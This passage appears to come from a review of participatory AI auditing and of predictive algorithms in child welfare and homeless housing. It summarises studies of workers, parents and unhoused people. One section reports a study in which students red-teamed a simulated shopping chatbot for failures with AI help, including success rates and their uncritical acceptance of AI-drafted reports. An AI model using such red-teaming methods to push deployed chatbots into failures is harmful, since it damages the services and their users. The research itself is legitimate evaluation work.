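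Ten industry practitioners then reviewed the results. They liked the explanations of who might be harmed, and several said that comments expressing surprise would help them decide what to fix first. One reasoned that if a finding surprised other users, it might also attract attention on Twitter. Deng and colleagues point out that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed. None of the reports concerned the practitioners' own products, so they were only imagining how they would use them. Because every student had the full platform, the trial can't show how many more problems they found than they would have with a plain text box.

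### Letting AI help the auditors

Students using WeAudit tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted. AI can produce prompts much faster. A system called PersonaTeaming, for example, uses AI-generated personas to vary the prompts in automated red-teaming. But if users are involved to contribute their own experience, handing this work to an AI might defeat that purpose.

For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Eunkyu Park and colleagues tested this with 71 students in February 2026. The students looked for failures in a simulated shopping chatbot, spending 12 minutes with AI assistance and 12 minutes without. About half had the assistance first. One AI assistant suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and a third drafted the report. In the results below, a turn is one message to the chatbot and its reply.

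| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 248 | 310 |
| Turns judged successful | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Turns rated high or critical in severity | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Kinds of approach tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Results differed widely between students, which the average does not show. Thirty-five had no success with or without AI. Among the other 36, the average success rate rose from about 8% without AI to 28% with it. With AI, individual students also tried a wider range of approaches and products, though the group as a whole had already tried every approach without it.

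It is less clear how many more real failures the students found, because they made the final decision on what counted as a "success" and no independent expert checked the conversations. The AI detector flagged 275 of the 310 assisted turns (89%), but the students counted only 51 as successes, so they did not follow it on at least 224 turns.

That makes another result harder to interpret. Students recorded the same type of failure as the detector on 264 of the 275 flagged turns, but this doesn't necessarily mean they deferred to it almost completely. Most of those turns cannot have been successes, so students could evidently record a type of failure without agreeing that one had occurred. The severity ratings are also hard to interpret, even without AI. Students rated 35 unassisted turns high or critical but judged only 11 successful, perhaps because they were rating how serious a failure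 would have been.

Still, there are signs that the assistance affected students' judgement. When AI was available, the messages they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time, about three times the rate without AI. Some students said they learned from the suggestions, which may explain the increase. But a detector that flags almost everything could also have made them readier to call an ordinary reply a failure. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations in future studies without knowing which involved AI assistance, which would help separate the two explanations.

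The clearest sign of weaker engagement is that students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. One student admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it". Leaving the drafts unchanged may still have been sensible, since students had only 12 minutes and a good draft needs no editing. But a company reading those reports would be getting the AI's account of the problem under a student's name.

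The assistants and the chatbot also ran on versions of the same Google model, Gemini 2.5, so they may have shared some blind spots. One of the four practitioners who reviewed the system worried that AI-generated prompts would "converge upon averages". Six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, although 24 said the suggestions had given them ideas they might not otherwise have had.

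On this evidence, AI is more useful for suggesting where to look than for deciding what counts as harm. An unhelpful suggestion wastes one of the user's messages, but the report can end up including an unhelpful verdict. A future version could ask users to record their own verdict before showing them the detector's, and keep both. Practitioners could then see where the two disagreed, which might reveal harms that only the user could notice.

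## Fieldwork and design workshops: public agencies and the people their algorithms affect

A family can't opt out of a child-maltreatment investigation the way someone can stop using an app. For years, the people who designed algorithms for child-welfare decisions rarely consulted those who would use them. Of the studies of US child-welfare algorithms covered by *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), only one had asked child-welfare workers about their concerns and needs. The Carnegie Mellon researchers have since studied these workers in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, and held workshops with parents whom agencies had investigated.

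### From a phone call to a decision

Allegheny County began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, describes how a report becomes a decision:

1. Someone, such as a teacher or relative, reports a concern about a child. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. For most other reports, which mainly concern neglect, the county can choose, and the score affects only these.
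2. A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family, and records the allegations and the people involved.
3. The screener runs the tool, which searches county records on everyone in the report, including past child-welfare cases and time in jail. It estimates the risk that a judge will remove each child from home within two years. Race is not one of the inputs.
4. The screener sees a score from 1 to 20 for the child at highest risk. If the score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16 in the home, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" notice instead, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate.
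5. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. Supervisors can overrule either default, and regularly do.

The investigator who then visits the family never sees the score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use at the end of October 2026.

That page says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but the model predicts removal from home. An agency can remove a child who would have been safe, or never hear about one who is in danger. A model trained on past removals therefore learns partly from the agency's own habits.

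### How workers used the score

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them at work. They saw screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made using the tool, and supervisors make 14 decisions. The paper's accounts of more unusual cases therefore come mostly from workers' memories.

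Workers tried to understand why a family had a high score. In one case, the tool had counted the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overruled it. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the tool did not account for, and the workers chose to investigate. They were also wary of high scores in custody disputes, where parents may repeatedly report each other and each report can push the score up.

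The county had published technical documents about the tool online, but it deliberately told its workers little, for fear that they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers experimented anyway, betting on what a score would be and running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Several came to believe that adding people to a report raised the score, when additional children actually lowered it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the inputs, and a screener compared using the tool to "religious faith".

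Some workers also went along with scores they disagreed with. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overruled the high-risk default, and workers believed there was an unspoken limit on doing so. Supervisors who overruled it had to write an explanation. When workers gave feedback on a score, the replies tended to explain why the score was right, and some workers stopped giving feedback. Agreement rates therefore overstate how much workers trust the tool.

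Part of the disagreement arose because workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicts risk two years ahead. A supervisor gave the example of a teenager reported only for missing school, who might get a high score because of the family's history with public services.

A technical fault in the tool's first year provided some evidence that workers can catch errors. The tool displayed some incorrect scores, but Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers' decisions matched the correct scores, which the workers hadn't seen, more closely than the displayed ones. This suggests that workers were using other information about the families, but it doesn't show that they would have done better than a correct score.

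### Workers, the score and the racial gap

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated high risk and nobody else. They measured disparity as the share of Black children's referrals (reports to the county) that led to an investigation, minus the same share for white children. The gap was 20 percentage points under the hypothetical policy and 9 points for workers using the score.

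After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The first three rows below give their new results. The last row, calculated from their counts of children at each risk level, shows a stricter policy of investigating only children whose scores triggered the high-risk default.

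| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, all rated high risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Score alone, high-risk default only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Under both policies, the score alone produces a larger gap than the workers do, but the size of the difference depends on the cut-off. The workers' gap hardly changed after the tool was introduced. They may have prevented the score from widening it, but these figures don't show that workers using the tool were much fairer than workers had been without it.

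A smaller gap also doesn't mean that decisions are better. A county that chose families by lottery would have almost no gap, but it would miss many children in danger and investigate many who were safe. Cheng and colleagues also compared accuracy, and first found that the score alone was correct in 51.0% of decisions, compared with 46.5% for workers. With the corrected data, workers did better, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data weren't enough to determine which was more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure because the test is whether a child later enters foster care, and an investigation can itself lead to that.

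The tool's developers object to the comparison. The county never meant the score to decide alone, although critics have worried that an agency short of money might one day let it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the exercise "purely theoretical" and compare workers' decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. In 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, the racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points from 10.9. Among the highest-risk referrals, it fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. The gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, though that estimate is less certain.

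Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract and still work with the county. Their results also contain some reasons for caution. The overall gap dropped sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then widened again, although the improvement lasted among the highest-risk referrals. The estimated effect also changed between versions of the study. The county's 2024 summary cites a draft in which the tool closed 83% of the gap among the highest-risk referrals, while the published figure is 65%.

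Other evaluations suggest the same thing but have different weaknesses. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), Stanford researchers commissioned by the county estimated that the gap in investigations had shrunk by 32%, but the result was not statistically significant. They compared 2015–16 with a period that included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, so much else had changed.

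Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills avoided that problem in an experiment in Larimer County, Colorado, by randomising workers' access to a similar score. *Better Together* (2025) reports that access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. However, only about 4% of the children in contact with the Colorado agency were Black, compared with about half of referrals in Allegheny County.

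These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because seeing the score could make workers more even-handed even if the score alone is less even-handed than they are. In Allegheny County, much of the improvement seems to come from the default to investigate high-risk referrals. If so, the pressure that workers resented may also have narrowed the gap.

The developers argue that decisions improved for both groups. The share of referrals that the county declined to investigate but in which a child entered foster care within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children. But among the highest-risk referrals, more investigations ended without a child being removed from the home. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that such investigations may still help families, such as by connecting them with services, though many of the parents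 in the Carnegie Mellon workshops would disagree.

### Parents and workers who questioned prediction itself

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen were parents who had been investigated by an agency or had otherwise been through the system, and 20 had worked for a child-welfare agency or trained in social work with children. Some belonged to both groups. After a ten-minute introduction to predictive models, participants discussed what an ideal system would look like and proposed changes. Most lived in New York or California, so the discussions were not specifically about the Allegheny tool.

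Of the 32 people who answered a survey question, 19 disagreed that such models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Many thought the models would bring more families under surveillance by an agency that punished parents for being poor. One mother described an investigation in which workers strip-searched her child and went through her cabinets. Choosing more consistently which families to investigate won't reassure people who object to the investigations themselves.

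Participants had other uses for the data. One argued that a family with six past cases showed that the agency had failed to help six times, so the records said more about the agency than about the family. Others suggested:

- using the records to evaluate caseworkers, foster homes and services
- building a tool to tell teachers and others who must report suspected abuse when not to report a family
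- using predictions to offer housing or childcare, although some feared that this would also expand surveillance
- giving families the money that agencies spend on predictive models
- hiring more carefully and giving workers fewer cases

Participants disagreed about how to change the child welfare system. All four participants in one workshop worked in child welfare and favoured abolishing it. Several parents were very critical of the system but preferred to shrink and reform it. A few participants thought a model with better data could reduce individual workers' biases until larger reforms arrived.

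The sample probably leaned towards critics, since 13 people were recruited through an organisation for affected parents. The county also objects that participants saw no evidence that such tools had reduced racial gaps. It defends prediction partly by pointing to screening before the tool, when screeners had more records than they could read and differed in their decisions. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away a quarter of the highest-risk ones, although those risk levels come from the tool itself.

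Many other agencies use checklists that workers fill in by hand. In California, researchers compared a checklist with a predictive model by looking at the 7% of children each rated most at risk. In the model's group, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% in the checklist's group.

The large increase in investigations that people feared has not happened in Allegheny County. The Stanford evaluation found that the share of discretionary referrals the county investigated rose by 2 percentage points, and the corrected data from Cheng and colleagues show no noticeable change. But these findings don't address the objection that many of these families need money or childcare more than an investigation.

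### Comic strips about a housing algorithm

Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied a system that an unnamed US county uses to decide who gets housing first. The county has room for fewer than half of the people who need housing, and it used to rank them with a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had exchanged sex for money. The algorithm uses government records instead. It predicts whether, over the next 12 months without housing, a person will visit an emergency room more than four times, have a publicly funded stay in a psychiatric hospital, or be booked into jail. The resulting score, from 1 to 10, determines the person's place on the waiting lists.

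The researchers spoke with four county workers, five people from non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. The sessions were one-to-one, so nobody had to criticise the county in front of its staff. The researchers used eight short comic strips, each about one stage of building the system, such as choosing the data. The comics made the county's long technical reports accessible to people who had trouble reading. The last panels were blank at first. Participants said what they thought the designers should do, read anonymous comments from other participants, and then saw what the designers had done.

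One participant, a service provider, pointed out that hospital stays and jail bookings cost public agencies money, so the system might be ranking people by how much they cost rather than how much they suffer. County workers said that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. Someone who used to go every week and then stops may have moved into a tent and become sicker, but the records would show an improvement. The records also miss people who avoid hospitals because staff have treated them badly, and people who rely on free clinics that keep no records.

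One county worker described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three. Workers could run an alternative assessment based on a questionnaire or ask the county for an exception, but they said managers discouraged them from using the alternative assessment.

Participants disagreed about whether a system should consider race. One service provider thought a system that ignored it couldn't be fair to people who face discrimination every day, while a Black participant without housing said race shouldn't matter because "everybody has their battles".

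Kuo and colleagues didn't check these criticisms against what later happened to applicants, so they can't say how often the score misjudges someone. But their study does answer a doubt that workers reported hearing inside the county, about whether people without technical training could say anything useful about the algorithm. Service providers had been able to discuss changes to the old questionnaire at least once a year, but after a few introductory sessions, nobody had asked them about the algorithm.

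### Asking before anyone builds

By the time the researchers showed people the comics, the county had been using the housing algorithm for more than two years. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), by Anna Kawakami and four co-authors, is meant for the period before an agency builds or buys anything. They designed it with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four public agencies and three advocacy groups. It contains questions for an agency to discuss when someone proposes an AI system, in four areas:

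- **Goals and intended use:** what problem the system should solve, and for whom.
- **Society and law:** how it could affect communities, and whether it would be lawful.
- **Data and modelling:** whether the available data can support the prediction.
- **Governance:** whether the agency can train its staff, oversee the system and respond when it fails.

For the housing algorithm, the questions about data might have led someone to ask whether emergency-room visits are a good measure of danger. The paper describes how the team designed the guidebook. This is weaker evidence than a trial that followed real proposals and recorded whether agencies changed or dropped any of them because of the discussion.

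Two earlier methods also involved stakeholders in the design. In value-sensitive algorithm design, which Haiyi Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers ask stakeholders about their values early on and later evaluate the result with them. Zhu's team tried the method on an algorithm that helped Wikipedia's volunteer groups recruit editors. For WeBuildAI (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a food charity whose donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each helped build a model of their own priorities. Each model's output then counted as a vote on where to send each donation.

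A computer can use the results of voting directly. But as Kuo and colleagues point out, participants who are asked only how an algorithm should rank people have no chance to say that ranking is the wrong approach. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (2022) proposes public deliberation for contentious policies, which would give them more opportunity to raise that objection.

### What participation changed

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn that organisations can use participation to make a system look legitimate without giving participants any power over it. On this view, consulting people may do harm, because a bad system becomes harder to oppose once its owner can say the community was involved. One workshop participant similarly speculated that the tool's inventors were running the study to prepare for objections.

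The record in Allegheny County supports much of this argument. In 2018, the county added the type of allegation to the model because workers had asked for it. In its 2024 summary, which discusses the findings of Kawakami and colleagues, the county promises a training module for new staff and better feedback when workers overrule the score. It also considers showing several scores for different outcomes. These changes would address some of the workers' complaints. But the county writes that the concerns from the parents' workshops "did not appear justified", and it has kept the tool.

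In the housing study, participants themselves made the clearest changes. Some service providers contacted the county about problems they had noticed, one participant decided to send in new medical documents, and a county worker planned to be more open with applicants about their scores. Those are real benefits, but Kuo and colleagues report no change to the algorithm.

Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between independence and influence. Because they worked independently of any agency, they could ask whether predictive models should exist at all, but no agency had any reason to listen to the answer. Researchers who work with an agency have more influence, but usually over smaller questions.

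People have stopped such systems, but mostly by opposing them. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and blocked it. Oregon stopped using a child-welfare algorithm after critics raised concerns about its effect on Black families. California abandoned its plans partly for similar reasons, even though its researchers had found the model better than the checklist at identifying children who would enter foster care. Parents who see foster care as the harm to avoid might not consider this an advantage.
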